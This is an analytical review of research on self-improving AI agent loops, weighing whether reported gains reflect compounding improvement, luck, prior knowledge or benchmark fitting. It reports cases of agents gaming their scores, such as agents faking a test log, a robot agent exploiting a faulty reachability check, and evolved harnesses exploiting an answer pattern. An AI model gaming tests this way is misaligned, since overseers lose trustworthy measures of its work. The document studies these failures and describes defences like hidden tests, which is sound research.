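Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the DGM and with the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which favours versions whose descendants score well. All three started from the same agent and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and HGM searched with 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs and additions to existing software, whereas ELITE's candidates attempt no benchmark tasks during the search. The scores below are averages of three runs, but the costs of the DGM and HGM come from one run each.

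| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Task evaluations during search | Search cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | $8 |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | $30 |

Access to scores added one to three points on SWE-bench Pro, or at most two tasks out of 60. Even this small difference may overstate how well the DGM and HGM did, because their final scores come from the same tasks that guided the search. On the other two benchmarks, only ELITE improved by more than about a point. Selecting by benchmark score made more difference with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, which started at 33.3% on SWE-bench Pro. ELITE raised its score to 45.6%, the DGM to 50.0% and HGM to 48.3%.

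Selection does improve scores on the benchmark used to select. In a variant of ELITE, the loop tested all seven edited copies on 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks and kept the best. In a single run, this variant scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did worse than the normal version on the other two benchmarks.

ELITE's gains therefore don't come only from fitting a benchmark, which rules out the simplest bounded-search explanation. But they don't establish compounding, because the frozen model may already have had knowledge of what a good coding agent looks like. The starting agent had obvious gaps. Its editor showed only the first 10,000 characters of a file and could change a file only by replacing all of it. A model with knowledge of how programmers work could find such faults by reading the code, and Ren and colleagues credit the model's programming knowledge with finding them.

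The timing of the gains supports this explanation. In one run, the first accepted update raised the score from 60.0% to 81.7%, and all later updates together added five points. That first update drew on seven separate edits to the starting agent, and six of those edited agents scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on their own. Making seven independent edits and keeping the best would have given a score of 83.3%, two tasks short of the DGM's average. Testing all seven on the 60 tasks would take 420 evaluations, about half as many as the DGM used. A single edit could achieve most of the available improvement, as we would expect if there were a limited number of improvements to find and the easiest came first.

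Another run fits that pattern less well. Ren and colleagues started from mini-swe-agent, an established harness, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The score rose from 71.7% to 73.3% after one accepted update, 80.0% after three and 83.3% after six, so most of the gain came after the first update. Prior knowledge could still explain the later gains if the model needed several rounds to put what it knew into code.

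A cleaner test would give the same model the same budget to write the best harness it could from scratch, without a loop. If that harness did as well, the loop would only have extracted knowledge the model already had. If it did worse, building and combining earlier versions would have added something. Ren and colleagues did not include this comparison. They also didn't match the three loops' budgets, so ELITE's low cost is a practical advantage rather than a controlled result.

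### Whether a reused harness repays its search

Comparing methods at equal search budgets may undervalue a good harness, because parallel sampling needs several attempts at every new task, whereas a harness search happens once and the resulting harness can be reused on any number of tasks. *HarnessX* (2026) makes this argument, describing harness evolution as upfront compute that is amortized over later use.

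The argument is correct as arithmetic. Let F be the cost of the search, measured in attempts with the original harness. Let k be the number of attempts per task that plain search needs to match the evolved harness, and e the cost of one attempt with the evolved harness, in the same unit. Each new task then saves k − e, and the search has paid for itself after

n = F / (k − e)

tasks. If e is as large as k, it never does.

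A realistic value of F is hundreds of attempts or more. *TransHarness* (2026) counted 200 attempts, or about 800 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), for a small search with a method called Meta-Harness. A search with another method, Self-Harness, took 1,000 attempts and 4.2 billion tokens. Most of the cost of such searches comes from running the agent. In *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (2026), running the agent cost $3,667, while analysing the attempts and editing the harness cost $256.

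The values of k and e below are illustrative.

| Search cost (F) | Attempts plain search needs (k) | Cost per attempt, evolved harness (e) | Tasks to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | Never |

A software company could exceed 500 tasks in a day, so the reply is strong if the harness helps on new tasks. If it doesn't, plain search needs only one attempt to match it, as the last row shows, no matter how often the company reuses the harness. Wang and colleagues found roughly no gain on their 34 held-out tasks.

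Other studies differ on how much of the improvement carries over to new tasks. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026), a small model gained 0.143 on the tasks used for development and 0.133 on held-out tasks, so nearly all of the improvement carried over. *Harmony Harness* (2026) reports both failed and successful transfer on BaxBench, a benchmark for secure code. The original harness scored 42.9, a harness that Meta-Harness had evolved on a different benchmark scored 39.3, and a harness that kept general lessons separate from benchmark-specific fixes scored 57.1.

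The cost per attempt matters too, because evolved harnesses often do more work on each attempt. El and colleagues measured the full cost per correct answer, including the cost of the search. The automatically designed agents cost more to run than the hand-written ones. On two of the four question sets, they were accurate enough to make up for the extra cost after about 15,000 questions, but they never broke even on the other two.

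ELITE is a better candidate for reuse because its search cost only $8. That would cover roughly 140 to 210 task evaluations at the DGM's and HGM's rates. If ELITE's harness saved one ordinary attempt per task, it would recover the $8 after about that many tasks. Nobody has measured that saving, but the improvement on two benchmarks outside the search makes it plausible.

Even then, reuse would justify the money spent on a loop without showing that the loop compounds. Showing compounding requires a comparison between improvers, such as the fixed-improver experiment in *Hyperagents*.

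## Whether gains grow or shrink with more iterations and more computation

Few studies compare improvers directly, but most record how the score changed as the loop ran. In most published records, the gains shrink, as we would expect from bounded search. Shrinking gains are good evidence against compounding only where the loop could improve its own improver, and in several of these studies it couldn't.

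### Most of the gain comes from the first version

*CoEvoBench* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five leading models as agent developers. Each developer started with the same weak agent, which had a minimal harness and ran on Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a small model not trained to follow instructions. The developer could retrain the model, rewrite the harness or both. It had 24 hours, four graphics processors and $100 for training examples from a larger model. The tasks were repairing software, working in a terminal, operating apps, telecom customer service, and using tools with a memory. Each developer had three runs at each kind of task.

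Developers could score candidate agents on a selection set, but could not see the tasks in it. Xiao and colleagues then tested the final agent on separate tasks. The starting agent averaged 1.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, the best developer, raised this to 31.2%. The instruction-trained version of the same small model scored 37.4% with an established harness.

In runs that improved, the first candidate typically produced about three quarters of the total gain. The first rise was the largest in 25 of the 28 improving runs that had been reviewed and found free of cheating. Xiao and colleagues also split the work that followed the first candidate into two halves, for runs that produced five or more candidates. A candidate in the second half was less than half as likely to beat the record as one in the first half.

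New records become rarer as any search goes on, so Xiao and colleagues compared these runs with versions in which they had shuffled the order of the candidates. Only candidates in the first half set records more often than in the shuffled runs, which suggests that feedback helped the developers only early on.

One would expect plain search to produce the large first jump too. Suppose a run tests ten candidates, each an independent attempt to fix the starting agent. The first attempt brings the average gain, and the best of ten exceeds that by 1.54 standard deviations. If the standard deviation is about a fifth of the average gain, the first attempt accounts for three quarters of the total gain.

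The result is weaker evidence against compounding than it looks. The starting agent could do almost nothing, so there was a lot of easy progress to make. The analysis also counts the first candidate as one step, however long it took. If a developer spent 12 of its 24 hours on that candidate, its gain per hour afterwards fell to a third, a much gentler decline than in gain per candidate. Most importantly, the developer and the agent were different systems, so improving the nine-billion-parameter agent does not make GPT-6 Astra a better developer. The experiment tests whether a fixed improver can use feedback from an improved agent to make the next improvement, and this became increasingly hard even for the best of these models.

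### Two late gains from retraining

The longest run, with 16 candidates, was one of Astra's attempts at AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. After quick early gains, only two candidates in a long stretch beat the best so far. Both times, Astra had first revised the harness and then retrained the model to work with it.

Xiao and colleagues examined an AppWorld run in detail. Its scores (the number of selection tasks solved, out of 51) suggest why both steps were needed.

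| Harness | Original weights | After first training | After second training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 30 | 35 | – |
| Revised version | 38 | 34 | 42 |

The first round of training helped under the earlier harness but hurt under the revised one, because the model had learned from examples produced with the earlier one. Training it again on a larger set of examples restored the benefit. A change to one part of the agent can therefore create room for improvement in the other, and a loop that can edit only the harness could not make such gains in the model. But part of the second gain only reversed the earlier loss, and two gains in one run are too few to show that the process continues. The scores also overstate the agent's performance, since the final agent in this run solved 42 of the selection tasks but only 22 of the 51 test tasks.

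In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2024), Zelikman and colleagues wrote a short program that uses a language model to improve other programs, then repeatedly applied it to its own code. Later versions were better at improving other programs when the model was GPT-4, but worse when it was GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, which are weaker models. Repeated self-application can therefore make an improver worse if the underlying model makes bad edits.

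### Plateaus that end after the agent changes its search

If a search is stuck because its procedure is poor, changing the procedure could help it make progress again. *Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that can do this. The agent, also called Organon, looks for better programs by generating variations on earlier ones. Between batches of attempts, it examines the results and can change how it chooses which programs to vary, instructs its helpers, stores what it has learned and diagnoses failures. It can also correct faults in how it makes these changes.

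They ran it once on each of 21 tasks, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 100 attempts per task. It typically made its first revision after four attempts and made 11 revisions in all. It beat three other evolutionary systems on each of ten programming-contest problems, with an average score of 2,479 compared with 2,056 for the next best.

Several plateaus ended after a revision:

- In a geometry problem about placing points in a triangle, the record stood for 35 attempts, until Organon gave programs that extended an earlier one more computing time.
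- In a problem about the autocorrelation of functions, the record stood for 41 attempts, until Organon showed its helpers the code of other strong candidates.
- In packing 26 circles into a square, progress stalled for 17 attempts, until Organon stored the best arrangement as data for its helpers to start from.

This timing is weak evidence that the revisions caused the gains. In a plain search with independent draws, a record set at attempt 40 has a 49% chance of standing for another 41 attempts. Long plateaus are therefore normal, and some end with a new record. With a revision about every nine attempts, almost any new record will come soon after a revision. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the timing what caused later progress.

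They also report that on 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. But the first revision came very early. Even under the same model of independent draws, 59% of the expected gain from 100 attempts comes after the fourth attempt if the starting program is of average quality, and about 80% does if it is one standard deviation better than average.

Breaking a plateau did not always lead to a better result. On the circle-packing and triangle problems, two rival systems finished with better scores than Organon, although neither can revise its whole procedure. In circle packing, everything after Organon's first revision contributed only 1% of the total gain.

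The case for crediting Organon is stronger in a few cases where the mechanism is clear. In one task, speeding up a calculation on a graphics processor, none of the first eight candidates improved on the starting program. Organon traced seven of the failures to a rule about how the code imported a library. With that fixed, it found a program 16 times as fast as the standard version. An agent can make this important discovery only once.

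Organon's wins over rival systems on the contest problems are also evidence for self-revision, but the comparison counted attempts rather than computation. On six of the 21 tasks, Organon added steps that checked or repaired a program before recording it as an attempt, so the count excludes the computation those steps used.

A proper test would be to copy the search at a plateau, let one copy revise its procedure, and continue the other with the old one. Running both copies several times with the same amount of computation would show how much the revision improved the results. Ahmed and colleagues call for repeated runs and controlled tests of individual revisions. *Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (2026) reports stepwise gains after plateaus when a separate agent revises the search procedure, and these gains need the same kind of test.

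### When the number of improvements is itself informative

A third system makes it easier to compare a record of improvements with what chance would produce. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built AIDE², in which one research agent rewrites another's code. Each version of the rewritten agent gets the same budget for a set of AI research tasks, so the number of versions tested is a fair measure of most of the work.

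Over eight days, the system tested 99 rewrites and accepted seven, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The average task score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. In two further runs, the system accepted four and two rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues interpret the main run as a sustained trend.

If every rewrite were an independent draw from the same distribution as the first agent, 99 rewrites would produce about 4.2 new records on average, close to the three runs' average of 4.3. The timing of the records in the main run fits that model less well. Independent draws would produce about 1.3 records from step 28 onwards, and the chance of getting five or more, as the main run did, is about 1%. Useful changes more likely accumulated, at least in this run, which was the most productive of the three.

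A fixed, human-designed agent proposed every rewrite in that run, so the accumulated gains still don't count as compounding. Later changes also didn't improve results on every benchmark. On four outside benchmarks, the agent from step 85 did best on two and the agent from step 47 did best on the other two.

### Curves over 15 iterations

Single runs make it hard to tell a real plateau from bad luck. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) reports held-out scores over 15 iterations, with ten runs for each condition. Claude Opus 5 repeatedly improved a program for one of six tasks, such as packing circles or playing the game 2048. Each session lasted up to 30 minutes and began from the code and notes saved in the previous session. Conditions differed only in a short statement of values in the agent's instructions.

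Across the six tasks, agents told to be open to change and to prefer bold transformations to safe adjustments finished ahead of agents without a value statement. Agents given the opposite values, which favour conservation, finished behind. Some differences appeared late. On circle packing, agents with "self-transcendence" values had an advantage in their final score but not in their average score over the whole run.

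Gains can therefore flatten while there are still improvements to find. A cautious agent may stop improving while a bolder one with the same model and time limit continues. The size of the search space also seems to matter. When the agents could write their whole program for 2048, final scores differed considerably between value statements. When Liang and colleagues fixed the game engine and let the agents tune only its settings, average scores changed little over the iterations.

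The improver behind these curves used the same model and harness throughout, although it could write tools for its later sessions. The curves help show how progress depends on the improver's habits, but they do not test whether the improver itself gets better.

### When people keep the loop running

A rising curve can also include improvements that people made. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) documents such a case in unusual detail. The system watched a simulated robot fail at household tasks, wrote new skills or installed new models for it, and tested each change. It ran for 123 rounds over several weeks. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge.

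The agents had some early success. By round 16, the robot had learned to look around for the condiments, which were out of view at the start. The agents had requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it and turned it into a working skill. But the robot never completed the fridge task. In the last 20 rounds it failed at the same steps every time, even though changes kept passing their tests.

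People were not allowed to write skills for the robot. They could only repair what Wang calls the harness (the evaluators, tests, memory and descriptions of the robot's hardware). They made 113 repairs, about twice the number of agent changes that the tests accepted. They also switched the agents to a newer model partway through. Judging the loop by a plot of accepted changes against rounds would credit it with progress that depended on all this help.

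Many of the repairs corrected what the agents were told or rewarded for. For example, the evaluator counted an object as reachable if it lay inside a sphere around the robot's arm. The agents learned to park the robot so that the object was exactly on the edge of the sphere, where the arm couldn't grasp it. Better optimization improved the robot's results on this faulty test but not its ability to grasp objects.

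The case also shows how a flat curve can hide real improvements. The fridge task has about 15 steps, and the robot has to complete them all. If improving one step raises its success rate by Δp, the success rate for the whole task rises by

ΔS = (chance of reaching the step) × Δp × (chance of completing all later steps).

If each step of a long task succeeds 80% of the time, raising one step to 90% adds less than half a percentage point to the success rate for the whole task. Wang found an example in round 118, when a better grasping skill won its tests on new scenes but the robot still didn't complete the fridge task.

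The final score can also make steady progress look like it is speeding up. If all 15 steps improve from 80% to 90%, success on the whole task rises by about 17 points, from 3.5% to 20.6%. If they then improve from 90% to 100%, it rises by another 79 points, even though each step improved by 10 points both times.

### Gain per unit of computation

If later iterations use more computation than earlier ones, gains are better measured per unit of computation than per iteration. The simplest records give the score and the total computation used at several points. In *Co-Evolving Agent Architectures and Interpretable Reasoning for Automated Optimization* (2026), agents for business planning problems reached 86.8% on test tasks after eight generations and about 411,000 tokens. Seven more generations used another 397,000 tokens, and the test score fell to 86.3%, while the score on the tasks that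 guided the search kept rising, from 87.4% to 88.7%.

Other studies report less of a slowdown, or don't report enough to tell. *Position* (2026) describes a loop called A-Evolve that kept improving from one step to 12, while a rival method soon levelled off. But the first step alone brought a substantial gain, so A-Evolve's improvement may still have been slowing. *MetaVideoAgent* (2026) plots the held-out accuracy of agents that answer questions about videos against the computation used in the search. Accuracy rose by 13 points, with an average of 3.5 million tokens used per run. The final agents averaged 51.5%, slightly less than the 52.2% for the best version saved in each run, so some of the late changes lowered accuracy.

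More generations don't reliably produce a better agent. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) retested the winners of 16 self-improvement runs eight times each and found that 11 were more reliable than the agents they started from. In four of these runs, all on banking tasks, the winner from generation 2 gained 5.4 points, the one from generation 9 gained 5.2, and the one from generation 11 gained only 0.8. The fourth winner, from A-Evolve's first generation, lost 1.2 points.

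*Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2026) provides the most careful measurements. Its system cannot improve itself, so the results are a good indication of how plain search behaves. The system used small frozen models to write programs for three geometry problems. The experiments varied the number of model calls from 8 to 512, and how those calls were divided between rounds of revision and parallel attempts within each round. They included ten runs of each setting.

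Scores rose smoothly with computation, without any sudden acceleration. Let V be the score as a fraction of the best published result, T the number of rounds and N the number of attempts per round. They found that the remaining gap roughly follows

log(1 − V) = β + a log T + b log N + c log T log N,

where β, a, b and c depend on the task and the model. With one attempt per round, the last two terms vanish, and each doubling of T shrinks the gap by a fixed percentage. For one of the models, Qwen3-8B, this was about 34% on packing circles, 22% on the triangle problem and 13% on a problem about spacing points evenly.

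If the gap on the triangle problem is 0.40, the next three doublings bring gains of about 0.09, 0.07 and 0.05. Each doubling takes twice as many model calls as the last, so the gain per call falls by a factor of about 2.6 each time. Xing and colleagues present the formula as a description of their data rather than a law that will hold elsewhere.

They also compared revision with making the same number of independent attempts. On the point-spacing problem, Qwen3-8B's advantage from revision was 0.102 with 128 calls but only 0.016 with 512, because independent attempts had nearly caught up. The larger Qwen3-14B still had an advantage of 0.115 with 512 calls. Whether revision's lead grows or shrinks can therefore depend on how close both methods are to the highest achievable score.

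The study also shows that a search can become much more efficient without a better model. Some runs get stuck early, so Xing and colleagues ran ten in parallel. They chose which run got the next call with a bandit algorithm, which favours runs that have done well but still tries the others. On the point-spacing problem, one version of this method reliably reached 95% of the best published result after 92 rounds, compared with 485 for a single run that always revised its best program.

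If a self-improving agent discovered this trick, its progress would speed up for a while. But people can find such tricks too, and each trick gives its gain only once, so a single speed-up is not enough to show compounding.

### A test based on the slope

The gains from plain search grow roughly with the logarithm of computation, because each further step up in quality multiplies the number of attempts needed. In a convenient approximation, the gain from a budget C is

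gain = h + s × log₂(C),

where h is a head start and s is the slope, or the number of points that each doubling of the budget adds. With bell-curve draws, or near the top of a capped score, the slope itself gradually shrinks.

A loop whose gains follow this curve may still be improving, but the curve doesn't suggest that it is getting better at improving. A slope that gets steeper from one generation of the agent to the next would be a clear sign of that. Researchers could look for it by extending the contest between early and late improvers to several generations and budgets. They should count both the computation the improver uses and the computation used to test its changes.

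The figures below are invented to illustrate what such a test could find. They show gains in points.

| Budget | Early improver | Later improver, head start only | Later improver, steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| 8 | 11 | 14 | 20 |
| 16 | 14 | 17 | 26 |

The improver with only a head start might have a few ready-made fixes from earlier generations, which help equally at every budget. The one with the steeper slope gains more from each doubling of computation. The two look identical at a budget of 2, so a comparison at a single budget cannot distinguish them. However, a gain of 14 points takes 16 units of computation with the head start and only 4 with the steeper slope.

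A single trick, like the bandit algorithm, could still make the slope steeper for one generation, so evidence for compounding would require the slope to increase over several generations. This matches what Sunehag calls recursive improvement, in which each generation makes further progress with less work while the evaluator and the rules for counting work stay fixed. Because every improver starts from the same agent, the rising difficulty that Burtsev describes does not distort the comparison.

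No published study appears to measure such a change in slope. For example, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two self-improving coding agents after 200 task evaluations each. The new method reached 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks, compared with 77.9% for the HGM, but final scores at one budget do not give a slope. The paper also plots progress against budget in a simulation, but the simulation assumes that the new method is better at finding faults.

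AIDE² comes closest. Srikanth and colleagues had one of its discovered agents make the rewrites, and it kept finding improvements. They could not clearly distinguish its performance from that of the human-designed agent, because the results were noisy and more runs would have been too expensive. Even a clear win would have shown only that a discovered agent outperformed a human-designed one, because the experiment did not compare successive generations with each other.

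Two overviews from 2026 treat the question as open. *What Improves, Who Drives It* calls for studying gains across generations together with the time and resources they take. Genewein and colleagues want researchers to work out a scaling law, a formula that links results to resources, for each way AI can improve itself.

Most research groups could afford a small version of this experiment. Each run can provide scores at all the smaller budgets too, so three generations with five runs each would take 15 searches. These would cost $330,000 at the original DGM's price of $22,000 per run. Ren and colleagues ran a DGM search with a cheaper model for $45, which would bring the total to about $700 before any extra testing. Noise could considerably increase the number of runs needed.

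## Whether gains survive fresh tasks and repeated runs

A slope or curve is only as reliable as the test scores behind it. A self-improvement loop keeps the versions that score well, including those that do so by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the test. To find out how much of a gain is real, researchers can test the finished agent on held-out tasks and run the whole loop again.

### How luck inflates the winner's score

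The earlier example of 80 equally good agents shows how much luck can inflate a winning score. Each agent solves 30% of tasks on average, but the top scorer gets about 44% on a set of 60 tasks. Its expected score on 60 new tasks is still 30%. Anyone who reported only the winning score would credit the loop with a gain of about 14 points, even though the agents had not improved.

This calculation assumes that all 4,800 attempts are independent. Researchers usually give every version the same tasks, and some tasks are easy for all versions while others are hopeless for all of them. Suppose every version solves 12 of the 60 tasks, no version solves another 36, and the remaining 12 are coin flips. The average score is still 30%, but the standard deviation between versions falls from about 6 points to 2.9, and the winner scores only about 37%. In general, if p is the true success rate, n the number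 of tasks and ρ the correlation between versions' scores that comes from sharing tasks, the best of 80 equal versions will score about

p + 2.43 × √(p(1 − p)(1 − ρ) / n).

The 2.43 is the number of standard deviations by which the best of 80 draws is expected to exceed the mean. In the example with shared tasks, ρ is 0.76, which halves the effect of luck.

In a real loop, some versions are better than others. If true ability varies as much as luck does, with a standard deviation of 6 points for each, the top-scoring version will lead the average by about 20 points on the original tasks and about 10 on fresh ones. So a drop on fresh tasks is normal and doesn't mean the whole gain was luck.

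In many harness-evolution experiments, gains shrink on held-out tasks. Ding and colleagues compared gains on the tasks that guided the search with gains on held-out tasks. Excluding one benchmark of simulated household tasks, the held-out gain was smaller in 13 of 15 cases and less than half as large in eight. When they chose the winner by its score on a separate set of validation tasks, the held-out score rose in ten of 16 cases and fell in six. Because the validation tasks are used to select the winner, its final test needs a third set of tasks.

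### Four kinds of held-out test

Researchers can hold out more than individual tasks. The tests below are roughly in order of severity, but each checks something different, so an agent can pass a severe test and fail a milder one.

| Test | What a surviving gain rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks from the same benchmark | Lucky selection and memorized answers | Shortcuts that work throughout the benchmark |
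| A different benchmark | Tricks tied to one benchmark's format or scoring | Losses on benchmarks that nobody checked |
| A different underlying model | Fixes for one model's quirks | Harnesses that barely use the model |
| Tasks written after the loop ended | Prior knowledge of the tasks | New tasks that copy the old template |

Some evolved harnesses fail even on unseen tasks from the same benchmark. Those that Wang and colleagues evolved on Terminal-Bench brought roughly no gain on 34 held-out tasks. But a harness can also pass this test by exploiting a pattern in the benchmark's questions. LiveMath is a multiple-choice test of research-level mathematics. In 21 of the 35 questions that guided Ding and colleagues' search, one option stated that another option was correct but that a stronger result could be proven, and the option that said this was always the right answer. All three evolution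 methods they tested found the pattern. With one evolved harness, a very small model correctly answered all 53 held-out questions that had such an option, but only 22 of the other 71. Without this breakdown, its overall held-out score of 60% would have looked like successful transfer.

A different benchmark would expose that trick, and it may also reveal losses. In *RSI-Env* (2026), an agent with the open-ended goal of improving itself edited its harness and raised its accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 65.2% to 73.2%. Its accuracy on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition rose from 53.3% to 56.7%, or one more question out of 30, but its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, fell. In a separate run with the goal of improving its knowledge, its GPQA Diamond score dropped to 53.0%. One extra benchmark is therefore too few to establish a general gain. *S3Gym*,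 which tests self-improvement across seven text-based games, also finds that gains depend heavily on the task and often fail to transfer.

Running the harness with a different model shows whether the edits only patched one model's weaknesses, but the test is uninformative if the harness no longer calls a model. On ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks, Ding and colleagues found that one evolved harness had become a 503-line program that solved every search task without calling the model, so it would score the same with any model.

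ALFWorld also shows why the date a task was written can matter. Ding and colleagues withheld several types of household task from the search, yet the evolved harnesses still solved nearly all of those tasks. They suggest that Claude Opus 4.8, which proposed the edits, already had knowledge of this well-known public benchmark and could use it to write recipes for the withheld tasks. Tasks written after the loop ended rule out such knowledge, unless they are old tasks with only the names changed.

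### How much results vary between runs

A held-out test can show that one finished agent is good, but other runs of the same loop might have produced worse agents. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated whole runs to measure this variation. They studied agents that browse websites and write notes for themselves after each task. One method, Agent Workflow Memory, saves step-by-step procedures from successful tasks. Another, ReasoningBank, saves more general lessons from successes and failures. The main experiments used GPT-5-mini on three benchmarks with 12 groups of tasks in total. They ran each method, and an agent without memory, three times with the same setup.

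Memory increased the standard deviation between runs in 17 of 24 comparisons (71%) and reduced it in five. On tasks that used the GitLab website, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 points without memory and 7.8 points with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so each increase is weak evidence on its own. The overall pattern is stronger evidence. If memory had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least 17 increases among the 22 changes would be below 1%. However, the comparisons aren't fully independent, because both methods share the same baseline runs.

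The order of the tasks mattered too. The WebArena benchmark happens to start with easier tasks, and in that order ReasoningBank raised the success rate from 54.8% to 56.3%. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank did 4.5 points worse than the agent without memory. The loss is the more important result, since the gain wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.23). That p-value suggests it would take roughly a dozen runs of each agent to detect a 1.5-point gain reliably.

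The notes showed some of the causes. The agents often advised themselves to use programming interfaces that their browser-only environment didn't support. When a map website failed to load, one agent estimated the distance with a formula for points on a sphere. This occasionally gave the right answer, so the agent saved the trick and used it more and more. Giving the note-writer clearer instructions, along with the scoring rules and error messages, recovered 31% of the loss.

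The gain from memory also shrank with a better starting agent. ReasoningBank's developers reported that memory raised their agent's score from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini-2.5-Pro. On the same number of WebArena tasks, Ye and colleagues' agent scored 55.3% without memory because it used a newer model and a better harness. So memory that helps one model can be largely redundant for a newer one.

These agents don't edit their own code, and nothing tests a note before the agent saves it. A loop like the DGM scores each new version, which should weed out some harmful changes. But any loop that builds on its earlier results can build on lucky early results, so its runs may diverge in the same way.

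*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) sensibly runs the first stage of its loop three times with GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it tests the harness from only one of these runs on unfamiliar kinds of tasks, so the repeats don't show how reliably the gains transfer.

### A benchmark for improving harnesses

A better way to test improvers is to build held-out tasks into the benchmark from the start. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) had nine models improve a harness for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which stayed fixed so that differences in its strength could not explain the gains. The improvers all worked through a second, shared harness that they could not edit. Each had up to 20 iterations and 48 hours, and could test its changes on 160 visible tasks. Its final harness was then tested on 448 held-out tasks. The tasks covered web search,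 office work and general agent work.

Huang and colleagues wanted tasks on which a better harness makes a difference. They ran 2,329 candidate tasks with 12 varied harnesses and measured how well the harnesses' results on each task correlated with their results on the rest. They discarded 397 tasks where this correlation was zero or negative, and from the remainder favoured the tasks most responsive to harness quality at each level of difficulty. This selection makes the benchmark useful for telling harnesses apart, but its results probably overstate how much a better harness would help on ordinary tasks.

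The starting harness scored 29.7 on the held-out tasks, which the improvers never saw. All nine improvers raised this score, by between 6.2 and 16.6 points. GPT-5.6 Sol did best with 46.3, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 45.8, while a combination of human-built harnesses scored 47.5. These large gains are evidence that harness evolution does more than fit its search tasks.

However, most of the improvement came from search tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the search score from 11.7 to 44.5 but the office score only from 38.4 to 41.6. Given the weights in the overall score, search accounts for about four fifths of the model's total gain. The starting harness could only run shell commands and submit an answer. GPT-5.6 Sol added tools to search the web and read pages, which are very useful but can be added only once.

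The ranking of the improvers is less certain, because Huang and colleagues ran each experiment only once. In addition, the 12 harnesses used to choose the tasks came from four models, three of which later took the top three places. Those three models may be the best improvers, but the selection may also have favoured tasks where the kinds of changes they tend to make improve results.

Huang and colleagues then repeated the evolution with other models running the harness.

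| Model running the harness | Starting harness | Evolved by Qwen3.7-Max | Evolved by GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.9 | 27.9 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29.7 | 41.5 | 43.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 38.0 | 42.7 | 48.4 |

The experiment supports the claim that an improver can produce a useful harness for each of several models, but not the paper's broader conclusion that the evolved harnesses transfer between models. Testing transfer would require running a harness evolved for one model, unchanged, with another. The overall scores also hide a large loss on general tasks, where Qwen3.7-Max's changes to the harness cut GLM-5.2's score from 73.4 to 46.9.

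### Improvement towards a vague goal

Evo-Bench gives its improvers tasks to work on and feedback on how well they are doing. *Aspire* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent only a goal in ordinary language, such as "become a better physicist". The agent must decide what the goal requires, find data, choose how to change itself and judge whether it has improved. It may edit its harness or train the model's weights. The final test has 520 hidden items written by experts, covering six goals.

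Agents routinely completed the steps of training and editing but seldom improved much. Gains from changing the weights were rare and unstable, and the best evolved harness still scored below Qwen-Agent, a harness built by people. Agents often trained on data that didn't match the goal, or trusted their own narrow tests, so gains on those tests didn't carry over to the hidden items. Further work sometimes erased earlier gains.

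Small improvements would be hard to detect in any one goal. If the items are evenly divided, each goal has about 87, and a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Even so, the contrast with Evo-Bench suggests that many loops may owe part of their success to the people who chose the test and supplied the scores. A plot of the agent's progress doesn't show that contribution.

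### When the agent games the score

A score reflects the ability it is meant to measure and anything else that raises it. Selecting by score rewards both, and exploiting the test is sometimes easier than getting better at the task. The DGM's agents faked a test log, and Wang's robot learned to park where its evaluator would wrongly count an object as within reach. Once a version with an exploit wins, its descendants inherit it, and if the loop finds one exploit after another, the rising scores can look like steady improvement. More tasks and more runs reduce the effect of luck, but a reliable exploit keeps working across them, which makes its gains look more convincing.

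Hidden tests make some exploits impossible. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 AI research tasks on which agents try to beat a working baseline. An agent can check its progress with a validation script, but its score comes from a hidden test, run in a clean environment that receives only the agent's submission. Before a task is added to the benchmark, other agents try to break its grader, and the developers treat any exploit that works as a fault to fix. A model also checks the record of each trial for rule-breaking.

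Hiding the answers doesn't help if the questions give them away, as in LiveMath. A hidden test also becomes less reliable if researchers run many loops and publish only the one that scores best on it, because they are again selecting for lucky results.

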